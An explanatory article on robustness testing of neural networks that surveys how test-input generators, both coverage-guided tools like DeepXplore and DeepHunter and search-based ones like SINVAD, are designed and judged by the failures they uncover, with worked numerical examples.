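# Robustness testing of AI models against input perturbations: how test generators are scored by the failures they uncover

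## What a robustness test is and what counts as a failure

Robustness testing checks whether an AI model's answer changes when its input is altered in ways that shouldn't matter. A tester takes an input that the model handles correctly, changes it slightly, and runs the model again. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after slight blurring, so an image classifier makes an error if it answers "cat" before the blur and "dog" afterward. Testers want thousands of these changed inputs, so they use a program called a test generator to make them. Many studies of test generators focus on how many errors they find and pay less attention to the quality of the inputs.

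Robustness testing of AI models grew out of the testing of ordinary software. In 1988 a class project under Barton Miller at the University of Wisconsin fed random input to Unix command-line programs and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of them. Miller named the technique fuzzing. The term "robustness testing" goes back to the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University, which tested operating systems. Failures in fuzzing were easy to recognize because the program crashed or hung. A neural network rarely crashes, so recognizing a failure usually requires knowing whether its answer is right. Systematic testing of deep neural networks is also much more recent. The earliest work in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) dates from 2017.

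### One test from start to finish

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a driving network tested on Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving platform. The network correctly chose a left turn for one photograph of a road, but chose a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same photograph.

The original photograph is the seed, an existing input with a known correct answer. The darkening is the perturbation, a controlled change that should not change the correct answer. A tester can usually apply a perturbation at several strengths, called perturbation levels. An oracle, which can be a person, a rule or another program, then decides whether the network's new output is right. The road in the darker picture still bends left, so the right turn is wrong and the picture counts as a failure, meaning one test input on which the model gives a wrong output.

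It matters that the network got the seed right, because if it had also steered into the guardrail on the original photograph, the darkening would not explain the failure. For this reason, Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four generators only on images that the model under test already classified correctly. *EMBERS* (2026) takes the same approach with deep research systems, which look up sources and compose an answer. Its generator starts from a pool of questions that the system has answered correctly. It also keeps promising inputs that have not yet caused a failure and changes them again, so one seed can produce a long series of variants.

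Test generators differ in how much access they need to the model. White-box generators, such as DeepXplore, use the model's internal values and its gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. Black-box generators use only the model's inputs and outputs. This makes them easier to reuse on other models, and they are the only choice when a company keeps its model's internals private.

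### Where the correct answer comes from

For an ordinary program, developers can write down what it should do, and testers can compare its output with that specification. A neural network's rules are in weights learned from training data, so its code reveals very little about how it will behave. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100 percent of the code while activating fewer than 10 percent of the network's units. Writing a specification afterwards is also impractical. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) points out that for a self-driving car, it would mean recreating the logic of a human driver.

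Software engineers call the difficulty of determining the correct output for a test input the oracle problem. Because of it, some regard machine learning systems as "non-testable". *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) traces this label to the purpose of the systems, which people build to answer questions that have no answer yet. One remedy is to run several independently trained models on the same input and treat disagreement as a sign of error, as DeepXplore does. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the technique in general can miss errors that separate systems share, because the systems then agree on a wrong answer.

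The more common remedy is older than deep learning. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, observed that testers usually throw away the tests a program passes, and proposed building new tests from them. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from one town to another has length 34. On a large map this is hard to check. But if all roads run both ways, the shortest route back must also have length 34. If the program returns a different number, the tester knows it is wrong in at least one direction, even without knowing the true distance. A rule about how outputs should relate when inputs change is called a metamorphic relation. It depends on knowledge of the domain and can be false. On a map with one-way streets, for example, the route back may well be longer.

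For an image classifier, the usual relation is that the changed image has the same correct label as its seed. This is a little stronger than the rule about routes, because the seed has a label, so the tester knows which of two conflicting outputs is wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) states explicitly that this relation is an assumption, one that studies of random image corruption commonly make. A perturbation is label-preserving if the relation holds for the given image; otherwise the reported failure may not be real, so testers have to check the validity of the changed inputs separately.

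Steering shows how much judgement can go into a relation. Tian and colleagues began with the rule that the steering angle should stay the same in rain, in fog or under slight blur. Taken literally this is too strict, since a car can safely tolerate small variations, and a strict rule yields many false alarms. A loose rule misses real errors. They settled on a tolerance taken from the network's own record:

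(human driver's angle − network's angle on the changed image)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on the original images)

The tester sets λ, and a larger value means fewer images are flagged. The images this rule flagged had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals. Part of that gap exists because the rule selects images with large errors.

Large rotations were harder to judge, because once a picture has turned by 30 degrees, nobody can say what the correct steering angle is without looking at its contents. Tian and colleagues therefore reported errors only for transformations under which the network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. This filter removes many false alarms, but it would also discard a transformation that broke the network on most images, because that would raise the average error too.

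### How large a change is

Testing a model on small perturbations requires a definition of "small". Two measures of size are standard for images. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel.

Suppose a greyscale image has 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing all 784 pixels by 0.2 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.2 and an L2 distance of √(784 × 0.04) = 5.6. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The single-pixel change is therefore five times as large as the overall brightness change under L-infinity, but less than a fifth as large under L2.

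The choice of distance measure determines which images a test allows. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of a handwritten 7 with a white dot beside it. An L-infinity limit must be 1 to allow the dot, but that limit also allows an entirely black image and an entirely white one, neither of which is a 7. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses such distances but acknowledges that none matches human perception perfectly.

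Fog or rotation fits neither measure well, because it changes many pixels but people can still easily recognize the image. Testers set the severity of these changes by level instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels. Levels are convenient but crude, because the same level can mean different amounts of change for different corruptions. Fog at level 3, for example, tends to hide an object more than a brightness change at level 3 does.

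### The robustness score

A setting is one perturbation, or a combination of perturbations, at stated levels. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) defines the basic score for a setting as the fraction of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under it.

| Setting | Images now misclassified | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, level 2 | 4 and 9 | 0.8 |
| Brightness, level 3 | 4, 7 and 10 | 0.7 |
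| Rotation, level 1 | 2 | 0.9 |

The definition covers a whole labelled test set, including inputs that the model got wrong before any change. If the model had misclassified image 9 from the start, its score without perturbation would be 0.9, and the blur would account for one lost image instead of two. Starting from correctly classified seeds avoids mistaking existing errors for ones the perturbation caused.

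Combinations of perturbations need their own tests because a lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur separately yet fail when it meets both. If a model scores 0.8 under blur and 0.7 under a brightness change, multiplying the two predicts 0.56 for both together, but only if the perturbations act independently, which nobody knows beforehand. Testing every combination takes many runs, since three perturbations with levels from 0 to 5 make 216 settings. Arif and colleagues ran only the settings with one or two perturbations and trained a second model to predict the rest. Its estimate of overall robustness was off by less than 7 percent, with 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs.

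The average of the three scores in the table is 0.8. But only images 1, 3, 5, 6 and 8 survive all three settings, so if somebody could choose the most damaging setting for each image, only half the images would survive. Both figures come from the same thirty outputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average-case performance over changes that occur in the world, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance over small changes tailored to the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* explains the difference by treating all the inputs on which a model errs as a region. Average-case robustness depends on how likely a random change is to land in that region, and worst-case robustness depends on how far away its nearest point is.

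A model can do well on average across input changes but badly in the worst case. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 trained models. Training against worst-case changes usually improved both average and worst-case robustness, but somewhat lowered accuracy on unchanged images. Methods aimed at the average kept that accuracy high but were less robust in the worst case. An average also depends on which changes the tester draws and how often, so it means little without that information. Adversarial attacks search for the worst case, but they can miss it.

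### Failures and faults

A fault is an underlying weakness in the model, and one fault can produce many failures. The six failures in the table may therefore come from fewer than six faults.

In ordinary software, it is easy to see how failures relate to the fault that causes them. Chen and colleagues describe a search program that should find a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25. Tests built from that success then use the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, and the program finds neither. Both failures come from a single fault, a line that adds 2 where it should add 1, and correcting that line fixes both.

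Researchers disagree about what a single error shows in a neural network, where nobody can point to a faulty line of code. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) says that a misprediction implies a fault in the network. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that a misclassification need not mean there is a bug, because no model can guarantee complete accuracy. The disagreement is partly about what "fault" means. Every failure has a fault if the word covers any cause of a wrong output. But if it covers only what a developer could find and repair, some failures may just be part of a learned model's ordinary error rate.

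In *CAFD*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) define faults as distinct root causes and call it "highly misleading" to compare methods of selecting test inputs by failure rate. Two test sets with the same number of failures may expose very different numbers of faults. A generator that keeps changing similar inputs is especially likely to produce many failures from few faults, and *EMBERS* names redundant failures as a risk of its own kind of search. Researchers have to estimate the number of faults, usually by grouping similar failures.

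### A score for the model and a score for the generator

A tester compares models by running them on the same inputs. ImageNet-C, for example, tests every network on the same 75 corruptions of the same photographs, so a difference in score comes from the networks. When the tester is comparing test generators instead, the model stays fixed and the inputs vary. Both results are percentages of wrong answers, but a generator's percentage depends on the inputs it produced as well as on the model.

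Mzoughi and colleagues ran their generators on correctly classified seeds, in ten batches of 100 per dataset. One generator, DeepFault, is a white-box tool that looks for units whose activity correlates with errors and changes the image to activate them. Another, AdvGAN, which the study classes as black-box, trains a second network to produce changes that make the tested model fail. The table gives the seed failure rate, which is the share of seeds for which at least one generated input makes the model fail, and the average size of change, which the study bases on L2 distance.

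| Model and dataset | DeepFault: seeds failing | DeepFault: average change | AdvGAN: seeds failing | AdvGAN: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 0.13 | 99.1% | 3.83 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.0% | 7.85 | 83.8% | 5.34 |
| EfficientNetB3, ImageNet (larger photographs) | 42.6% | 5.79 | 32.0% | 1.28 |

Every result in the first row is for the same LeNet-5 model, which looks nearly flawless when tested only with DeepFault and hopeless when tested only with AdvGAN. DeepFault uncovered fewer failures even though it has white-box access to the model. On the other two datasets it uncovered more than AdvGAN, so neither generator is better overall.

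The size of the changes may partly explain the difference in failure rates. In every row, the generator that made larger changes also made more seeds fail, and on the digits AdvGAN's changes were about thirty times as large as DeepFault's. But size cannot fully explain the difference, because on another measure, meant to track what people notice, AdvGAN's digits were slightly closer to their seeds than DeepFault's. A high failure rate also doesn't guarantee useful tests. Another generator in the study, SinVAD, reached 100 percent on ImageNet with invalid inputs such as black images.

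Still, AdvGAN's rate of 99.1 percent is more informative about LeNet-5 than DeepFault's 1.0 percent. AdvGAN could produce a wrong answer from almost every seed, and each wrong answer is a real error by LeNet-5 if the altered image is still a legible digit. The 1.0 percent shows only that DeepFault seldom found a wrong answer at its default settings and with very small changes.

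## Generators guided by neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. A test cannot reveal a bug in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a warning that bugs may remain. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number. Random inputs will almost never include that number, but a coverage report would show which code had not run.

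DeepXplore brought this idea to neural networks. Almost any input runs all of a network's code, so Pei and colleagues counted active units, also called neurons, instead of executed lines. Each unit computes a number from the outputs of earlier units, and a higher number has more influence on later ones. The paper describes a small network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one unit that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Pictures that strongly activate both are rare, so ordinary testing would probably miss that the network mistakes a clown for a car. Inputs that activate new parts of the network should therefore reveal new errors.

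Neuron coverage counts each unit separately, so it does not measure whether one input activates both units together, as the clown does. A picture of a pale face and a picture of a red car would cover both units between them. Adding the clown picture would then not increase coverage, although it is the only one of the three that reveals the error.

### Counting active units

Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input:

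neuron coverage = units above the threshold on at least one input ÷ all units

This is a coarse measure, and a few inputs can bring it close to its maximum. DeepGauge, a set of coverage criteria from 2018, includes a finer one called k-multisection neuron coverage. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the tester records each unit's lowest and highest output on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections. An input covers a section if the unit's output falls inside it:

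k-multisection coverage = sections covered ÷ (k × number of units)

For example, a tiny network could take a two-pixel image as input, with brightness p on the left and q on the right, each between 0 and 1. Unit A outputs p − q and unit B outputs q − p, with negative values replaced by 0. Unit C outputs the average of p and q. In this example, every unit's output ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, the threshold is 0.5, and k is 4, so each section is 0.25 wide.

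| Test image (p, q) | A | B | C | Neuron coverage so far | 4-section coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| (0.2, 1.0) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

The second image activates unit B for the first time, which completes neuron coverage. The third image is almost black and activates no units, but it puts unit C's output in a new section. Neither score depends on whether the network classified the images correctly. DeepGauge also defines neuron boundary coverage, which counts how many units have had their output pushed below or above its training range by the tests.

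Real networks are harder to cover. At a threshold of 0.75, MNIST's 10,000 test images covered 57.7 percent of the units in LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, and 83.6 percent in the larger LeNet-5. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, so percentages are comparable only at the same threshold.

Pei and colleagues also checked whether active units reflect what an image contains. In LeNet-5, an image activated about 84 of the 268 units. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active units on average, compared with 45.9 for two images of different digits. Coverage therefore responds to variety among inputs, at least in their classes, but this comparison does not test whether it also responds to errors.

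### Disagreement between models in DeepXplore

DeepXplore searches for inputs that make independently trained models disagree and that also activate neurons that earlier inputs did not activate. Pei and colleagues combined the two goals because a search for coverage alone may find few errors, while one guided only by disagreement may keep finding versions of the same error.

The program starts from a seed that all the models put in the same class, for example "car". It picks one model at random and one unit that no test has activated yet. Then it changes the image to increase this quantity:

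(sum of the other models' confidence in "car") − λ₁ × (the picked model's confidence in "car") + λ₂ × (the inactive unit's output)

The tester sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which Pei and colleagues set to 1 and 0.1 for images. With those weights, if the other two models have confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the picked model has 0.7 and the unit outputs 0.2, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02. A change to the image might bring these numbers to 0.85, 0.75, 0.3 and 0.6, which raises the total to 1.36. The coverage term accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.34 gain.

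DeepXplore uses gradients to calculate which change to the pixels raises the total fastest. It takes a step in that direction and repeats the process until the models disagree. It then saves the image, updates its record of active units and moves on to the next seed. Constraints keep the changes realistic. For photographs, the program may brighten or darken the whole image, cover one rectangle, or add several small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android malware, it may only add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components, so that the app still works.

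Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 models with 2,000 seeds each and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per model. Its neuron coverage was on average 34.4 percent higher than that of the same number of randomly chosen test inputs.

They also measured the coverage term's effect in three runs on handwritten digits, comparing λ₂ = 0, which switches the term off, with λ₂ = 1. Switching it on raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 percent, from 871 to 776 in the first run. The images also ended up 7 to 30 percent further from their seeds, measured by the sum of all pixel changes.

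Pei and colleagues took the greater distance as a sign of diversity. They thought the program found fewer disagreements because it spent less effort on variants of the same error. That may be right, but the distance is weak evidence for it. They measured how far each image was from its own seed, and in this experiment the program could only brighten or darken whole images. A larger distance therefore mostly means a stronger change in brightness, and is little help in judging how many kinds of error the program found.

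DeepXplore also needs several models for the same task, and they must differ enough to disagree. When Pei and colleagues trained two versions of LeNet-1 on data that differed by a single image, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. DLFuzz, from 2018, needs only one model. It changes a seed image to make the model more likely to misclassify it and to activate selected units. Guo and colleagues' rules select units that earlier tests activated often or rarely, units with large weights, and units with outputs near the activation threshold. DLFuzz keeps a changed image for further mutation if it adds coverage and stays close enough to its seed.

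### DeepHunter's fuzzing loop

Modern fuzzers for ordinary software keep a pool of inputs, change them at random, and add a changed input to the pool if it reaches new code. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, adapted this loop to image classifiers. Their program works on batches because a network can process many images at once:

1. Choose a batch of images from the pool. A new batch has the highest chance of selection, and its chance falls with each use, down to a fixed minimum.
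2. Sample images from the batch and decide how many variants to make of each. Images that have changed little so far get more variants, because they have more room to change.
3. Mutate each image with a random transformation at a random strength. Four transformations alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation).
4. Check that the variant is within the permitted limits, and try another mutation if it is not.
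5. Run the model. If it gives a wrong answer, record the variant as a failure and leave it out of the pool.
6. Gather the variants that passed into a new batch and measure its coverage. Add the batch to the pool if it covers something new.
7. Return to the first step until the time runs out, which took 24 hours in the experiments.

The limits in step 4 allow a mutation to change fewer than a fraction α of the pixels by any amount, or any number of pixels by less than a fraction β of the brightness scale. With α at 0.02 and β at 0.2, for example, a mutation of a 28-by-28 image could turn 15 pixels from black to white, or shift every pixel by up to 50 of the 255 brightness steps.

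Rotating an image would immediately exceed these limits, so DeepHunter allows only one pixel-moving transformation per image and measures later changes from the moved version. This assumes that the moved image still shows the same thing as the seed, so the transformation's settings have to be conservative.

Inputs that pass the test matter in this loop because later mutations build on them. When neuron coverage guided the search on ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs, coverage stopped rising after 24 batches and the program found no failures. Nothing new entered the pool after that, so every variant was one mutation away from an existing image, and a single small mutation seldom caused an error. Under the other five coverage criteria, the search found between 6,100 and 7,900 failures in the same model. Coverage feedback may therefore help partly because it lets changes accumulate.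 If so, keeping some passing variants at random might help too.

Larger gains in coverage did not lead to more failures either. Across seven models, searches guided by k-multisection coverage raised it from an average of 28.8 percent to 75.8 percent and found about 34,600 failures. Searches guided by boundary coverage raised it only from 0.4 to 10.8 percent on average but found about 49,000 failures.

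Xie and colleagues also used the variants that did not cause failures to compare models. They generated images for a fully trained LeNet-5, kept those it classified correctly, and ran them on two versions from earlier in training. The two versions had similar accuracy on the ordinary test set, at 98.3 and 98.9 percent, but scored 88.4 and 96.9 percent on the images from the search guided by boundary coverage. The larger gap made the less trained version much easier to identify.

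Later tools kept the loop but changed the mutations. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) replaced the fixed transformations with a trained image-generating network. It used a separate classifier to extract features from each new image and its seed, and discarded the new image if the two sets of features were not similar enough.

### Does higher coverage reveal more errors?

Larger test sets tend to contain more failures, and adding inputs can raise neuron coverage but never lower it. Comparing small and large test sets will therefore show a link between coverage and failures even if coverage doesn't help find failures. A fair evaluation of coverage has to keep test set size fixed or raise coverage directly.

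In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues argued that researchers had credited coverage with failures it did not cause. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to fool a model, were spread throughout the space that fine-grained criteria divide into sections, while natural images occupied very little of it. A generator that searches for wrong answers can therefore find them almost anywhere, and its coverage rises as a by-product. When Li and colleagues compared equal-sized sets of natural images, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the share of misclassified inputs. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* also warns that coverage may be a poor guide for natural inputs.

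Harel-Canada and colleagues raised coverage directly. For their study *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), they added a term to existing adversarial attacks that makes the outputs of units more varied. They then examined the resulting test sets for failures, for how natural the images looked, and for output impartiality, which is how evenly the model's predictions are spread over the classes:

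output impartiality = −Σ p log p ÷ log (number of classes)

Here p is the share of test inputs that the model assigns to a class, and the sum runs over all classes. With ten classes, the score is 1 if every class gets a tenth of the predictions and 0 if one class gets them all. If two classes get half each, the score is log 2 ÷ log 10, or about 0.3.

Higher neuron coverage led to fewer failures, less natural images and more lopsided predictions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed coverage themselves. It also agrees with the fall from 871 to 776 disagreements in DeepXplore. But in both cases the coverage term competed with the search for wrong answers, and almost any extra goal would have reduced the number of failures found. The result counts against adding neuron coverage to such a search, but is less relevant to DeepHunter, which uses coverage only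 to decide which inputs to keep.

Researchers have also tested whether coverage is related to a model's robustness. Guo and colleagues report that Dong and colleagues (2020) found only a weak correlation between coverage and two measures of robustness. One was the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change as its input changes. The other was CLEVER, an estimate of the smallest input change that would alter the model's answer. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared DeepHunter with PGD, an adversarial attack that follows the gradient of the model's error. They found that adding coverage-increasing inputs to the training data does not necessarily make a model more robust.

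Yang and colleagues repeated that comparison and extended it to a larger model and higher-resolution images in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Gradient-based methods again uncovered more failures than coverage-driven ones. But retraining a model on the failures found by gradient-based methods did not fix those found by coverage-driven methods, so a tester who used only gradient-based methods would have missed some weaknesses. This is a good reason to run both kinds of generator, but it does not prove that the coverage-driven methods found those weaknesses because of coverage, since the two kinds also change images in different ways.

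Some coverage criteria track failures better than others. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan and colleagues (2024) on test sets of equal size with different shares of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with the share of errors, while neuron coverage and similar criteria did not. Surprise coverage measures how much the network's internal outputs on a test input differ from those on the training data, and counts how many levels of difference a test set includes. Neuron coverage responded better to the number of classes in a set. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that some criteria correlate with violations of metamorphic relations, but the correlations vary with test set size, the relation and the dataset.

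### Better criteria, or none

Some researchers conclude from these findings that neuron coverage measures the wrong thing. In ordinary software, a path through the code corresponds to a piece of the program's logic, such as handling a failed login, but a unit's output exceeding 0.75 has no such meaning. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines coverage over the units that contribute most to a decision.

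They find these units with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. If a network's score for "dog" is 6, the method divides those 6 points among the units of the previous layer, perhaps 4 to one unit and 1 to each of two others. It then divides each unit's points among the units before it, so that every layer's points add up to 6. The units with the most points in each layer form the input's critical decision path. The researchers extract these paths from the training data and merge similar ones within each class. A new input adds coverage if its path differs from the merged paths, or if it follows a similar path but the units on it have different output values.

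Blocking the outputs along a path changed the network's prediction in 98.9 percent of cases on average, so the paths do matter to the decisions. Criteria based on these paths could also distinguish test sets of equal size that contained different numbers of natural errors. Li and colleagues had found that earlier criteria could not do this. The result answers the objection that coverage ignores errors. To guide a generator, however, a criterion must also lead the search to errors it would otherwise miss, which is harder than telling finished test sets apart.

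NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead measures how much the outputs of a layer's units vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, object that NLC departs from two basic principles of coverage, that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter. Measures of variation can easily break the first principle. For example, if a unit outputs 0 and 1 on two tests, the variance is 0.25, but a third test with an output of 0.5 lowers it to 0.17. Both principles matter in fuzzing because a fuzzing loop keeps tests that raise the score. Kim and colleagues also question how the original experiments ranked test sets from worse to better, and therefore whether those experiments support NLC.

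*RobOT*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, abandons coverage altogether because developers fix neural networks differently from ordinary programs. A test that reveals a bug in a program is clearly useful, since a programmer can patch the bug. But developers usually respond to a network's failures by retraining it, so a test is useful only if retraining on it improves the model.

RobOT therefore rates tests by the model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, which is high when the model has little confidence in the correct answer. Its simpler measure, zero-order loss, is just the loss on the test input. But some seeds produce high losses much more easily than others, which makes scores from different seeds hard to compare. First-order loss instead estimates how much further the loss could rise within the permitted distance of the seed:

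first-order loss = largest value of (x′ − x) · gradient, over all permitted inputs x′

Here x is the current test input, and the gradient is the gradient of the loss at x. Suppose the input is a single pixel with a seed value of 0.5, the tester permits values from 0.4 to 0.6, and the loss rises by 2 per unit of brightness. Moving from the seed to 0.6 would raise the loss by about 0.2, so the score at the seed is 0.2. At 0.6, no permitted move raises the loss further, so the score is 0. A score near zero means that the search has found roughly the highest loss near that seed. For L2 distance, Wang and colleagues use a simpler formula, the permitted distance times the length of the gradient.

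RobOT generates tests with these measures, adds them to the training data and retrains the model. It then attacks a separate set of images, measures the model's accuracy on them, and repeats the cycle until that accuracy is high enough or the budget runs out. RobOT improved robustness by 67.02 percent on average, 50.65 percent more than DeepGini, which selects tests on which the model is uncertain.

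Wang and colleagues defined robustness as accuracy under two gradient-based attacks. This somewhat favours RobOT, whose measures come from research on training models against such attacks. The results show that loss is a good guide for this kind of robustness, but not that it would find more failures from fog or rotation, or a wider variety of faults.

### How researchers evaluate these generators

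Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and recorded what the studies of generators measured. One study can appear in several rows.

| What the studies measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Number or share of generated inputs, usually those that cause errors | 36 |
| Coverage reached or gained | 29 |
| Validity of inputs, by automatic measures | 18 |
| Validity of inputs, by human inspection | 18 |
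| Diversity of errors | 9 |
| Effect of coverage guidance | 8 |
| Number of seeds that led to an error | 3 |

Studies of generators guided by neuron coverage mostly report failure counts and coverage scores. Far fewer test whether the guidance itself made a difference. If a study reports high coverage and many failures but includes no run without guidance, readers cannot separate the effect of coverage guidance from the effects of the mutations and the computing time.

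Guo and colleagues conclude that higher coverage does not necessarily improve error detection, and that the effect of coverage on generation needs more research. They recommend new criteria tied directly to what the tester wants to find, such as coverage of the regions where a model has low confidence. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, with 64 of the papers using MNIST and 50 using a LeNet model. Researchers have designed coverage criteria for a few other kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind current language models. But coverage-guided testing of GPT-style models is largely unexplored, according to the survey, and recording the billions of internal values in a large model would take a lot of computation and memory.

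## Generators guided by a search objective

A test generator can also search for wrong answers directly, without recording what happens inside the model. *Automated Support for Unit Test Generation* (2021), a tutorial on testing ordinary software, compares such a search to a person working through a problem by guessing, checking the result and guessing again. A program can do the same if it has a formula, called a fitness function, for calculating how close each guess came.

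For a classifier, the fitness function can use the model's confidence in each class. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, used the margin between the right class and its closest rival:

fitness = confidence in the right class − highest confidence in any wrong class

The fitness is positive while the model is right and negative once it fails, so the search tries to lower it. A driving model has no classes, so for a simulated car they used its position on the road:

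fitness = half the lane's width − the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane

In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays up to 1.5 metres from the centre has a fitness of 0.5. A car that strays 2.2 metres has left the lane, and its fitness is −0.2.

### One round of a search

Evolutionary algorithms run such a search on a population of candidates. In each generation, they score every candidate, keep the best ones, and make copies of these with random changes, called mutations. Some algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two candidates.

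Suppose the seed is a handwritten 5, and the program makes four variants by slightly moving its strokes:

| Candidate | Confidence in 5 | Strongest wrong class | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.06 (for 6) | 0.84 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.25 (for 6) | 0.45 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.30 (for 9) | 0.32 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.03 (for 3) | 0.92 |

The model reads all four correctly, so a program that recorded only right and wrong answers could not choose between them. B and C have the lowest fitness scores, so the program keeps them and makes two mutated copies of each. B's copies score 0.54 and 0.15, and C's score 0.39 and −0.11. The last score is negative because the model now has a confidence of 0.41 in 5 and 0.52 in 9. That copy is a failure, and finding it took eight model runs. The program then keeps the two candidates with the lowest scores of the six, −0.11 and 0.15, as parents for the next generation.

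The score does not show why the last copy failed. The classifier may have misread a clear 5, or the moved strokes may have closed a loop, so that people would also read a 9. Making a 5 look more like a 9 is an effective way to lower the fitness, so this kind of search will tend to produce ambiguous images along with real errors.

A search can also get stuck. If every small change to the current candidates raises their fitness, the program will keep returning to the same few images, even if there are failures elsewhere. If a model returns only its answer, without confidence scores, the search has much less information to guide it.

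### Three places to search

In the example, a mutation moved the strokes of a digit, but it could also have changed single pixels. This choice determines which images the search can reach. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, distinguish three approaches:

| What the search changes | What it can reach | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
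| Pixels | Images close to a seed | Large changes look like static, and small ones leave other valid images untested |
| Internal numbers of an image-generating model | New images with other shapes, positions and backgrounds | The generating model draws badly or has gaps in what it learned |
| A structured description, such as the curves of a digit | Realistic variants that obey explicit rules | Somebody has to write the description, and the search cannot change anything it leaves out |

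A search over pixels can produce too many unrealistic images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and almost none of them look like a digit. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, demonstrated the problem by running the same simple search from random starting points, once over pixels and once with their own method, Sinvad. Each search looked for an image with a chosen level of surprise, the measure behind surprise coverage. Both reached that goal and did equally well on the fitness function, but the pixel search produced an image that looked like static, while Sinvad produced one that looked like a digit.

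Sinvad uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together on real images. The encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns a list back into an image. The possible lists make up the latent space, and Sinvad mutates these lists instead of the pixels. For handwritten digits, the list had 400 numbers, about half as many as the image has pixels. The main advantage therefore probably comes from the decoder, which has learned to turn most lists into images that look like digits, rather than from the shorter list.

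To find a failure near a seed, Sinvad encodes the seed, adds random noise to make a population, and uses this fitness function:

fitness = infinity, if the model's answer has not changed; otherwise, the latent distance between the new image and the seed

Unlike the margin, this function cannot guide the search before the first failure. The program relies on noise to cause that failure, then looks for others closer to the seed. The resulting images lie near the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another. When Kang and colleagues switched off random units of a digit classifier, its confidence scores varied more than five times as much on Sinvad's images as on ordinary test images. However, their example of such an image could be a 4 or a 9, and if people cannot tell which digit an image shows, it is poor evidence that the model made an error.

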